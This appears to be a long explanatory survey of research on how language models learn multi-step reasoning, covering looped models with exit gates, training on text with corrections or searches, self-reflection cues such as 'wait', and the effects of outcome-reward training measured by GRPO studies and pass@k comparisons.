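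Looped language models, which run the same layers repeatedly, apply this idea to transformers. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained one, Huginn, with a randomly chosen number of loops so that it would work at many depths. The network therefore didn't control its own depth during training. A separate rule can stop the loop for each token once the vectors barely change from one loop to the next.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, did let the network choose. The smaller of their Ouro models has 24 layers and runs them up to four times, for the depth of a 96-layer network. After each loop, a small component called an exit gate gives a probability of stopping. The training loss averages the losses at the different depths, weighted by the probability of stopping at each. With only two depths it would be

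(1 − g)ℓ_1 + gℓ_2,

where g is the probability of going on to the second loop. The slope with respect to g is ℓ_2 − ℓ_1, so gradient descent raises g whenever the second loop predicts better.

It usually does. Zhu and colleagues explain that the gate then shifts toward the later loops, which get more of the training signal and improve further, until the gate always uses the maximum depth. So the next-token loss alone did train these networks to work longer, but on easy tokens as well as hard ones.

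To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added a term that rewards the gate for spreading its probability over the available depths. They then froze the rest of the network and trained the gate on how much each loop had actually helped. If a loop reduced the loss on a token by I nats, the target probability of continuing was

w = σ(50(I − 0.005)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The 0.005 acts as a price for another loop, much like Graves's charge. An improvement of 0.1 nats gives a target of .99. But a loop that brings no improvement at all still gives .44, so these settings never push the gate to stop with much confidence.

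The released models varied their depth much less than intended. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, found that most tokens stopped after two or three loops, depending on the threshold the user sets. Almost none stopped after one, and most stopped at the same depth as the token before. The researchers attribute this to the added term, which applies to every token separately and so pushes an easy comma and a hard digit toward the same spread of depths.

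The variation that remains is still useful. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both Ouro and Huginn were more accurate when each token could stop separately than at a fixed depth with the same average. In Mishra and colleagues' results, the reasoning-tuned version of the larger Ouro model averaged 48.9 percent on six benchmarks at a fixed depth of two and 61.8 percent at three. With the gate on and an average depth of 2.30, it scored 58.5 percent. Running a random 30 percent of the questions at depth three and the rest at depth two would have given about 52.8 percent, so the gate seems to add loops where they help.

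Mishra and colleagues address this by applying the added term to the average over a batch of tokens, so individual tokens can still differ. In the 160-million-parameter models they trained this way, depth varied widely from token to token. In the samples they inspected, the tokens that stopped early were easy ones such as commas and spaces. This was a small check on small models, and they say they lacked the resources to test the method at a larger scale.

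Other developers have also added something to the plain loss:

- *CHASE* (2026) uses a term like Ouro's to keep a different looped architecture from settling on a single depth.
- *LoopRPT* (2026) adds reinforcement learning, mainly on tokens that a teacher model finds uncertain.
- *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a method that gives extra loops to tokens that a separate, frozen model got wrong on its first pass.

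### Why this pressure doesn't lengthen the trace

An exit gate learns to continue because the slope, ℓ_2 − ℓ_1, measures the benefit of another loop. In the earlier example of worked and bare solutions, the slope was q − 0.1, which does not depend on how much the working helps. The slopes differ because an extra loop leaves the text unchanged, so training can score both depths on the same true token. A written reasoning token takes up a place in the text, and training penalizes the model for predicting it unless the author wrote it too.

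Even inside the network, the loss can reward a computation that the model never learns. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, working backwards from the goal would have reduced the loss on the first step, but the models never learned to do it. Some problems also need more sequential steps than a fixed number of layers can provide.

When the training text includes the working, hidden work and written work support each other. Suppose a solution lists the primes below 20 before giving their sum. The gradient from the loss on "77" flows back to the hidden vectors at "11", "13", "17" and "19", and trains the network to do computation there that helps predict the sum. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to use written steps well, but it doesn't reward writing steps that the author would have left out.

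## Can a model learn to check and correct itself from text alone?

If authors leave their mistakes and corrections in the text, the next-token loss rewards a model for learning to correct mistakes. To predict such text well, the model has to detect wrong steps and predict that the author will correct them. Two groups tested this by generating text full of mistakes and training models on it.

### Mistakes followed by corrections

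In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) define "retry data" as text in which a wrong step is immediately followed by its correction, such as "A, so B; no, that's a mistake; A, so C". They point out that articles on the internet contain hardly any, because writers who notice an error delete it. It also wasn't obvious that retry data would help, since a model that learns to predict wrong steps might learn to write them.

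The controlled test used word problems written by a program. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of several schools, and the solution works them out one at a time. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small, so the difficulty is choosing the right order. The usual mistake is to start on a quantity before the ones it depends on are known. The program can insert mistakes of this kind and correct them without introducing other errors.

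Models pretrained on retry data solved 94 percent of problems, compared with 78 percent for models pretrained on the same number of tokens of error-free solutions, according to the slides for *Physics of Language Models*. Within a reasonable range, more mistakes in the data meant higher accuracy. The researchers inserted mistakes at up to about half of the steps.

This works because the model has to predict, at the end of every step, whether the text will continue or retract the step. Suppose a third of the written steps are wrong and the text retracts each one immediately. A network that can't tell right steps from wrong ones then has an average loss of 0.64 nats at these points, compared with zero for a network that always can. Training therefore directly rewards detecting errors. It also makes a retraction the most probable continuation after a mistake, and this carries over to the model's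 own mistakes if they resemble the inserted ones.

A calibrated model trained on text with mistakes should make them as often as they appear in that text. Ye and colleagues found that the model rarely did, even with mistakes at half of the steps. Decoding that favors the most probable tokens could explain this. If a mistake occurs half the time and is equally likely to be any of five wrong steps, each wrong step has a probability of 10 percent and the right one has 50 percent, so greedy decoding picks the right one. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities should bring the mistakes back.

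Noticing an error was much easier to learn than fixing it. The researchers took a model that had seen only error-free solutions and fine-tuned a small number of its weights to flag wrong steps, which it then did with over 99 percent accuracy. The model evidently already had most of the information it needed. When they let it redo each step it had flagged, its answers became more accurate, but the second attempt was only another random draw. Teaching the model to write the correction itself was harder. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on retry data brought no significant gain. Retraining all the weights helped, given enough retry data, but that is close to continuing the pretraining.

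Real mistakes with reliable corrections are hard to collect, so Ye and colleagues also tried fake ones. They took a correct solution, inserted a step that belongs later, and then returned to the right step. Creating these mistakes requires no understanding of the solution. According to the slides, the method raised accuracy to 91 percent. The researchers don't claim that their synthetic data would directly improve a commercial model.

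### Learning to search

A retry repairs one step. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a model on entire searches, including the ones that failed. Their task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. With 2, 3, 8 and 10 and a target of 46, part of a search might read like this (an invented example in plain words):

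> 10 + 8 = 18, leaving 2, 3, 18. 18 × 3 = 54, leaving 2, 54. 54 − 2 = 52, not 46. Go back to 2, 3, 8, 10. 10 × 3 = 30, leaving 2, 8, 30. 8 × 2 = 16, leaving 16, 30. 16 + 30 = 46. Goal reached.

There are 24 options for the first move (six pairs of numbers and four operations), 12 for the second and 4 for the third, which makes 1,152 possible sequences. The researchers wrote 12 simple search programs and recorded 500,000 of their searches as text. Only about 57 percent of these searches reached the target. The researchers then trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on this text, and a second one on the shortest correct solution to each of the same 500,000 problems. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.27 percent and the model trained on correct solutions solved 25.73 percent, although the second model had seen far more correct answers.

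The comparison is uneven in one respect, because the searching model can try many combinations before it reaches its length limit, while the other model has a single attempt. But the searching model learned to keep trying through next-token prediction, without being told to. It learned the arithmetic and bookkeeping in the same way, whereas the search programs had them built in.

The model also inherited the programs' limits. It solved slightly fewer problems than the programs did on average, which is about what a good imitator would be expected to do. Gandhi and colleagues had to use rewards to get beyond those limits. They trained the model further on its own successful searches and, in a separate experiment, used reinforcement learning that took account of correctness and length. The resulting models solved 36 percent of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the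 12 programs could solve.

### Planted errors and the word "Wait,"

Both experiments used text with far more corrections than people normally publish. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested whether ordinary text contains enough for a model to learn to correct itself. It used 40 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of the openly documented OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. None had been through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

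Each checkpoint received a question, a chain of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and then the word "Wait,". The researchers recorded whether the checkpoint then gave the right answer. In one version of the test, a stronger model had planted the error, and in the other, the reasoning was the checkpoint's own failed attempt. The questions came from six datasets covering logic puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), programs (CRUXEval, in two forms), school mathematics (GSM8K and a cleaned-up version of it) and trivia.

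| Dataset | Planted errors: checkpoints that corrected at least one, of 40 | Correlation of accuracy with log compute | Own errors: checkpoints that corrected at least one, of 40 | Correlation of accuracy with log compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40 | 0.73 | 35 | 0.44 |
| CRUXEval, predict the input | 31 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.69 |
| CRUXEval, predict the output | 40 | 0.72 | 22 | 0.38 |
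| GSM8K | 40 | 0.84 | 28 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 40 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.32 |
| TriviaQA | 40 | 0.72 | 22 | 0.09 |
| Total or average | 231 of 240 | 0.76 | 154 of 240 | 0.36 |

Some self-correction appeared very early in pretraining. A 7B checkpoint trained on 198 billion tokens, about a twentieth of its eventual total, continued a logic puzzle with "we forgot the cow!" and gave a new answer. Accuracy on planted errors rose steadily with the amount of pretraining, and the average correlation of 0.76 covers only these errors. The relation was much weaker for the checkpoints' own errors. With more training, the models flagged problems in their own work more often (correlations of 0.49 to 0.88), but they frequently failed to correct them.

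The standard behind the count of 154 pairs was lenient. A checkpoint needed only one right answer on a dataset, and any right answer counted as reflection, even if it was a lucky second guess and the text never mentioned a mistake. But the questions were unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong.

They also tested what the word "Wait," contributes, using planted errors in GSM8K-Platinum. With nothing added, the models still recovered from some errors, usually without acknowledging them, and did so more often as training went on. They recovered much more often after "Wait, I made a mistake". Results with "Wait," alone fell in between. When a model responded to it by acknowledging an error, it did about as well as when the prompt had announced the mistake, and otherwise it did about as well as with nothing added.

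The test leaves out the decision to check. The chance that a model corrects an error unprompted is roughly

P(it stops to check) × P(it finds the right answer, given that it has stopped).

The researchers added "Wait,", which set the first factor to 1, and measured the second. The argument about next-token prediction is mainly about the first factor. Every chain of reasoning in the test also contained an error, so a model that abandoned its answer whenever it read "Wait," would have scored no worse, though in normal use it would discard many correct answers.

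### How often base models reflect unprompted

DeepSeek's developers had reported that self-reflection emerged in R1-Zero during reinforcement learning, in what became known as its "aha moment". In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model R1-Zero was trained from, on 500 mathematics questions. The prompt told the model to think before answering but didn't ask it to check anything. In one answer it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another it wrote that it would verify the conditions of the problem again.

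Such cases are hard to count. A keyword search also finds "increase k and check again", which is an ordinary step in a calculation, and a language model judge sometimes labels a plain solution as reflection. Liu and colleagues therefore counted only what both methods detected. They sampled eight answers per question and counted the question if any of them contained reflection, which makes the behavior look more common than it is. If 5 percent of answers contained it, about a third of the questions would count. Their data still show that the behavior existed before any training with rewards. R1-Zero reflected more often and solved far more problems than its base model. But on nearly half of the questions they examined, R1-Zero's answers with reflection were no more accurate than its answers without it.

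Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, tested a much smaller base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. About 0.6 percent of its answers contained a word such as "wait" or "reconsider". A version of the same model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces used such words in nearly every answer.

The researchers then gave the base model a trace from the fine-tuned model, cut off just before the word "wait". The base model now reflected in 18.6 percent of cases. They interpret this as a hidden capacity that pretraining had already built. It also fits the account of imitation in the earlier sections, because the base model predicts likely text, and a text that opens with someone thinking aloud is more likely to continue with second thoughts. The two readings are compatible, since the model had learned what reconsidering looks like and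 where it belongs but seldom produced the kind of text that contains it.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues add that the base model's internal vectors differ between places that lead to reflection and places that don't, most clearly in the last layers. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the last layer's vectors have to differ wherever the network gives "wait" a different probability.

### Tracing the word "wait"

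In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to find when in training models start writing "wait". They sampled solutions to MATH-500 problems from 120 models and checkpoints and counted how many times each used the word per thousand tokens.

Their main comparison covers 18 zero-RL runs (outcome rewards with no fine-tuning first) from base models that lacked the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-32B, went from 10.8 to 91.4 percent accuracy and wrote the word 4 times in almost 2.4 million tokens. Similar openings such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't replace it.

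The gains in accuracy are hard to interpret because several of the base models scored badly only under the prompt format used for the comparison. Kou and colleagues put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 16.9 percent before reinforcement learning and 76.0 percent after it. Liu and colleagues got 69.0 percent from the same base model by giving it the question with no prompt format. The two evaluations differ in other ways too, but much of the apparent improvement may come from the model getting used to the format. This doesn't affect the finding about the word "wait", but it makes the runs weaker evidence that a model can learn to reason far better without ever writing it.

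The exception among the 18 is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B. Its base wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 0.29 per thousand tokens, mostly in real self-corrections. The result held under other sampling settings, but a model trained from Qwen3-14B with the same recipe stayed under the threshold. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the smaller base, since Qwen3's developers describe a pretraining stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data. They can't confirm this, because the developers don't say whether that stage included reasoning traces.

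Models that often write "wait" learned to do so from their training data. Of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from a base that didn't use the word, 13 started using it, at a median rate of 3.54 times per thousand tokens. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, begins its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. The change is easiest to see in Olmo 3, because its developers released the intermediate checkpoints. The 7B model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per thousand tokens at the end of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, which included thinking traces.

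The comparison shows at which stage of training the change happened, but not which documents caused it. The early checkpoint got only 0.1 percent of the problems right, compared with 35.7 percent after mid-training, so it may have written few proper solutions where "wait" could appear. A smaller experiment supports the explanation more directly. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on just 512 correct traces whose sentences began with "Wait", the model wrote the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens.

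Once a model has the word, reinforcement learning can do almost anything to it:

| Starting model | Training with outcome rewards | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B base | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B base | General-Reasoner | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 7B base | Released RL-Zero version | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B base | Released RL-Zero version | 4.95 | 6.62 |
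| Olmo 3 7B after fine-tuning | Released Think version | 3.86 | 4.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuned on 512 "Wait" traces | The researchers' own recipe | 7.52 | 0 |

The training recipe matters as well as the starting point. When Kou and colleagues applied theirs to the Olmo 3 base for 400 steps, the rate of "wait" fell slightly, whereas the released run had raised it by more than half at the same stage. In the last row of the table, the word vanished as accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent. Solutions also became much shorter, so the model might have dropped "wait" just to fit within the length limit. The researchers repeated the run with a much higher limit, and the word disappeared again.

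### The word and the behavior

A model can check its work without writing "wait", for instance by putting its answer back into the original equation. Liu and colleagues found that model families prefer different phrases, with "double-check" and "recheck" most frequent in Qwen2.5 models and "think again" favored by Llama models. So the models in the 17 runs without "wait" may still have checked their work, and Kou and colleagues say that they measured the word, not the reflection behind it.

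A model can also write "wait" and change nothing. To find out what the word indicates, Kou and colleagues gave models the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error. The Olmo 3 base model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 47.1 percent of the cases with an error and 19.9 percent of those without. The word tended to appear where something was wrong, so the model had learned more than a verbal habit from mid-training. After the released RL-Zero training, it wrote "wait" in 73.7 percent of the cases with an error and 25.4 percent of those without. Reinforcement learning made the word a better signal of errors, although it also produced more false alarms. The researchers had predicted that "wait" would lose its meaning as it became more common.

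A panel of experts, working blind, marked which of 60 sentences from the same two models actually revised something. After weighting to represent each model's output, the share of sentences that did so rose from 1.3 percent in the base model to 15.9 percent after reinforcement learning, a much steeper rise than that of the word. Sixty sentences are too few for a firm estimate, but if the pattern holds, this model learned the word from its training text and much of the habit of revising from the rewards. The researchers also tried two language models as judges, and the labels from one showed revisions becoming rarer, which is a warning for the many studies that rely on such judges.

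### Base models that have already read reasoning traces

Recent base models often write "wait" before any training with rewards. Kou and colleagues measured 4.18 uses per thousand tokens for SmolLM3-3B and 4.95 for MiMo-7B, both pretrained on text that included reasoning data. The four Qwen3.5 bases they tested range from 0.93 to 1.96. Liu and colleagues had earlier suspected that developers trained the older Qwen2.5-Math bases on questions joined to answers, because these models answer questions best with no prompt format.

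We can't tell from models trained on reasoning traces whether next-token prediction on ordinary text teaches a model to check itself, since those models may be imitating the traces. The traces may come from a model that learned to check itself through outcome rewards, as with OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA fine-tuned on responses by DeepSeek-R1. Next-token prediction would then be passing on a habit that another kind of training had produced. If a developer applies rewards to such a model and it starts to reflect more, the rewards may only have amplified a habit it already had.

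A clean test would need a base model that can solve the problems and whose documented training text contains no reasoning traces. OLMo-2 comes fairly close, since Essential AI describes its training text as organic web data. When prompted with "Wait,", its checkpoints corrected many planted errors and a few of their own. Kou and colleagues found that without that prompt, the 7B base model writes "wait" about once every 6,000 tokens.

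## What does outcome-reward training add?

Outcome-reward training gives intermediate steps credit for the correct answers they lead to, which next-token prediction does not. The model writes the steps itself, and the reward depends on the answer that follows them. Training therefore makes a token more probable if it makes a correct answer more likely, even if no author would have written that token.

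### How the reward reaches the trace

The reward R is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a question x, the gradient of the average reward J is

∇J = E[(R − b) Σ_t ∇ log p(o_t | x, o_1 … o_(t−1))]

where o_1, o_2 and so on are the tokens of one attempt, trace and answer alike. The baseline b is usually the average reward over the attempts at the same question. Subtracting it reduces noise without changing the direction of the average update. If two of eight attempts succeed, b is 0.25. Training then pushes up the probability of every token in the two correct attempts, with a weight of 0.75, and pushes down every token in the six wrong ones, with a weight of 0.25.

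In the earlier invented example, the model was right 95 percent of the time when it worked a problem out and 30 percent when it didn't. Next-token training pulled q, the share of worked solutions, back to 10 percent, because the slope of the loss was q − 0.1. The average reward is 0.30 + 0.65q, and its slope with respect to the same score is 0.65q(1 − q), which is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so outcome-reward training keeps raising q. The 0.65 is the difference between the two accuracies, so the slope is proportional to how much working improves accuracy. If working made the model less accurate, the same training would teach it to answer immediately.

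The push is weak when q is close to zero, because the model then produces few worked solutions to reinforce. The model also learns nothing from a question when all its attempts fail or all succeed, because R then equals b every time.

As DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in this way, the model's accuracy rose and its responses grew steadily longer. Other groups reproduced this pattern with different algorithms. Liu and colleagues note that many researchers took the growing length as a sign of advanced reasoning such as self-reflection. Researchers can calculate the growth in length by hand if the task is simple enough.

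### Why solutions grow longer: the product of 50 signs

In the sign-multiplication task of Tsilivis and colleagues, a fraction p of the training solutions include every running product, and the rest give only the final product. After next-token training, the model's accuracy when sampled is (1 + p)/2. With greedy decoding, the model first outputs the first number of the input. The odds of a long solution are then p to (1 − p)/2, so the model continues only if p is above 1/3. Otherwise it stops there and is right half the time by chance.

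The simplest of the three reward methods they tried is called STaR. The model samples solutions, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. A share p of the samples are long and correct, and a share (1 − p)/2 are short and correct. Among the solutions that survive, the long ones therefore make up

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p).

In each round, the filter keeps all the long solutions and half the short ones. The model then matches this new mix, which doubles the odds of a long solution, and the next round starts from there.

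| Round | Share of long solutions | Odds | Accuracy when sampled | Accuracy with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 to 9 | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 2 to 9 | 59% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 4 to 9 | 65% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 8 to 9 | 74% | 100% |

Starting from 1 percent, the share of long solutions passes the threshold after six rounds, and starting from 0.1 percent, after nine. All of the improvement during these rounds comes from the model writing long solutions more often. It doesn't get better at multiplying signs; its long solutions were already correct, and its short ones are still guesses.

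By the same reasoning, each round on other tasks multiplies the odds of a worked solution by the ratio of the two accuracies. In the invented example, this ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, so the share of worked solutions would rise from 10 percent to 26, 53 and then 78 percent over three rounds.

In the runs with 50 numbers, a quarter of the training solutions were long. After about 10 million sequences of next-token training alone, greedy decoding was still at chance accuracy. Once the researchers switched to rewards, it reached 100 percent after a tiny fraction as many sequences, and its solutions grew from 1 number to 50. This held for most settings they tried. STaR became unstable when they sampled at a high temperature and checked only the final number. When they started the rewards too early in training, the solutions could grow longer without the model learning the task.

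Tsilivis and colleagues also prove the main results for a simplified model built from linear predictors. In that model, the number of rounds needed grows only with log((1 − p)/p), so training stays practical provided long solutions aren't exponentially rare in the input length.

### Multiplication and school mathematics

The researchers next trained GPT-2 models from scratch to multiply two numbers of four, five or seven digits. Some training examples included the steps of the grade-school method. When only 10 or 25 percent did, greedy accuracy stayed near zero throughout next-token training, although in some runs sampled accuracy jumped to about the share of examples with steps. After the switch to rewards, greedy accuracy rose quickly, in some cases from almost 0 to 100 percent. The threshold for greedy decoding was close to one half, as we'd expect if the first symbol already shows whether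 a solution is long or short, which it does in their examples.

The method failed in the hardest setting, where the numbers had seven digits and 10 percent of the examples showed working. None of the three runs learned the long form, even after 38 hours on a graphics processor, so the rewards had no long answers to reinforce.

Tsilivis and colleagues then fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K solutions, only about 5 percent of which included the intermediate steps. Accuracy improved but leveled off below that of a model fine-tuned on complete solutions. Training with outcome rewards quickly closed the gap, even from a checkpoint fine-tuned for only one pass through the data, and the responses grew longer. With further training, the model surpassed the comparison model, and its solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest that the early gains come from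 the rare worked solutions and the later gains from what the model learned in pretraining.

This account assumes that the training data already contains correct long solutions, so it explains how they can go from rare to dominant but not where they come from. It also applies when long solutions aren't computationally necessary. A shallow transformer can represent the product of any number of signs, but learning to do so from answers alone takes an unreasonable number of examples. So a model's solutions can get longer during training because the long form is easier to learn, even when a network of the same depth could in principle compute the answer in one pass.

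### Length without thought

Part of the growth in length can come from the way the training loss is written. R1-Zero's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a group of G attempts at the same question. Leaving out a safeguard that limits the size of each update, it maximizes

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t A_i log p(o_(i,t) | x, o_(i,1) … o_(i,t−1)),

where |o_i| is the number of tokens in attempt i. The advantage A_i is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

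Liu and colleagues point out that dividing by |o_i|, the number of tokens in an attempt, gives each token less weight in a longer attempt. If a wrong attempt has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 when the attempt has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 when it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong attempt less strongly. Among correct attempts, the tokens of short ones get a larger boost. Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a separate bias by giving extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

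Dr. GRPO is GRPO with both divisions removed. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained with each method, its responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after reward gains slowed, which Dr. GRPO largely prevented. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers much shorter and kept accuracy about the same. So some of the growth under GRPO accompanied better answers, and some was a by-product of the formula. We can't tell from a model this small how much of R1-Zero's growth came from the bias.

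Liu and colleagues also found this division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every chunk of text has the same length.

Useless tokens can also persist under an unbiased loss, because every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit. Over many attempts, the increases and decreases in a useless phrase's probability should cancel out, since attempts that contain it succeed no more often than the others. But each update uses only a few attempts per question, so a useless phrase can be reinforced because it happened to appear in the successful ones.

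A model can also keep writing a phrase after it stops being useful. Suppose a model has to approve or reject loan applications, and at first it decides correctly only when its trace mentions the applicant's income. Later it learns to use the income directly when it writes the decision. The reward then neither favors nor penalizes the sentence about income, so the model may keep writing it. Some researchers call such leftovers "vestigial reasoning", by analogy with organs that have lost their function. A small penalty for each token would create pressure to drop them, much as Graves's penalty on computation created pressure for his network to stop early.

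In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect on 40 puzzle tasks. They cut a model's trace off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full trace. They used the average difference to measure how much the trace matters. For instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, this measure fell during outcome-reward training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. They also measured how clearly the trace pointed to the answer. On the tasks where both measures ended low, a version of the model trained to answer without a trace did about as well or better.

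On a matrix-manipulation task, for example, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to vague plans. The measure rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Many of the traces had mattered little from the start, so not all of these were cases of useful reasoning losing its function. The results also come from small models and puzzles that the models could often learn to solve directly. On such tasks the reward does little to keep the reasoning useful, but this may not hold for problems that the model can't solve without reasoning.

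### New abilities or old ones used more often?

In the task with signs, the model could already write perfect solutions and just didn't do so often enough. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is what outcome-reward training does in general. They compared base models with their trained versions by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability s, then

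pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

The trained models solved more problems than the base models with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when both had enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model already contains all the correct lines of reasoning. On their account, training makes those lines easier to sample but narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

Two invented problems show how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves one problem 20 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0.01 percent. Average accuracy in one attempt rises from about 10 to 45 percent. If each model gets 256 attempts and needs only one success, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92 percent chance of solving the second, for an average of 96 percent. The trained model also almost certainly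 solves the first, but it has only a 2.5 percent chance of solving the second, so its average is 51 percent.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was correct. Many of these comparisons rely on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once.

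They therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They had another language model check the reasoning several times, and they inspected doubtful cases by hand. Under ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was much smaller on two easier benchmarks, and training did not improve results on a third that contained many physics problems.

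Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding right answers can improve reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share c of the attempts reason correctly, the average reward is cα + (1 − c)β. The expected reward for correct reasoning is (1 − c)(α − β) above this average, and for faulty reasoning it is c(α − β) below. Training therefore favors correct reasoning as long as α is greater than β, even if many faulty attempts reach the right answer.

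But outcome reward stops pushing the model toward better reasoning on a question once every attempt gets the right answer. In their training run, after 400 steps the model answered most of the fully learned questions correctly almost every time. Yet for the median fully learned question, the checker accepted the reasoning behind only about 70 percent of the correct answers. The checker is also a model and can make mistakes, so that figure may be off.

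### How solid are the crossings?

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) tests whether the curves really cross. Estimates for neighboring values of k reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars at each k can't establish a crossing. Yang instead used a method that treats each curve as a whole and tested nine public models, including four that were among Yue and colleagues' main evidence. Only one model showed a statistically supported crossing, and that crossing was no longer supported after a correction for testing nine models.

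The length limit also affects the result. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit on 30.6 percent of its attempts, compared with 12.2 percent for DeepScaleR, a trained version. Unfinished attempts count as wrong, so a tight limit makes the base model look worse. On the same 1,000 problems, the two curves didn't cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed at 16,000 without statistical support, and crossed at 32,000 with it.

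Yang then used the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems that didn't overlap with DeepScaleR's training set. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. The results didn't reliably show that two 7-billion-parameter models fell behind at up to 128 attempts. In separate controlled runs starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, all four models trained with GRPO fell behind the base at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A model trained by ordinary fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

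Outcome rewards can make a model much better on most hard problems and still leave it unable to solve a few that its base model could. One base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Across the models Yang studied, the losses came from 2 to 3 percent of the problems the base could solve, and on these the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. On the other problems that the base had solved just once, the trained model typically succeeded two to seven times as often.

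Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute diversity collapse to training for too long. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual technical name for outcome-reward training.) If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. It can only concentrate probability on the solutions the model already favors. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, their model's average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

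During this training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that the decline isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence that training created new abilities, because a base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

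### What would count as a new ability?

A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model has some chance of producing any possible solution. In this sense, no solution that appears after outcome-reward training is entirely new. The dispute is about how rare a solution can be in the base model's output and still count as within its ability.

Outcome rewards also teach little when correct solutions are rare. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will produce a correct solution in fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new patterns of reasoning give standard training nothing to reinforce. It proposes choosing the training problems in a better order.

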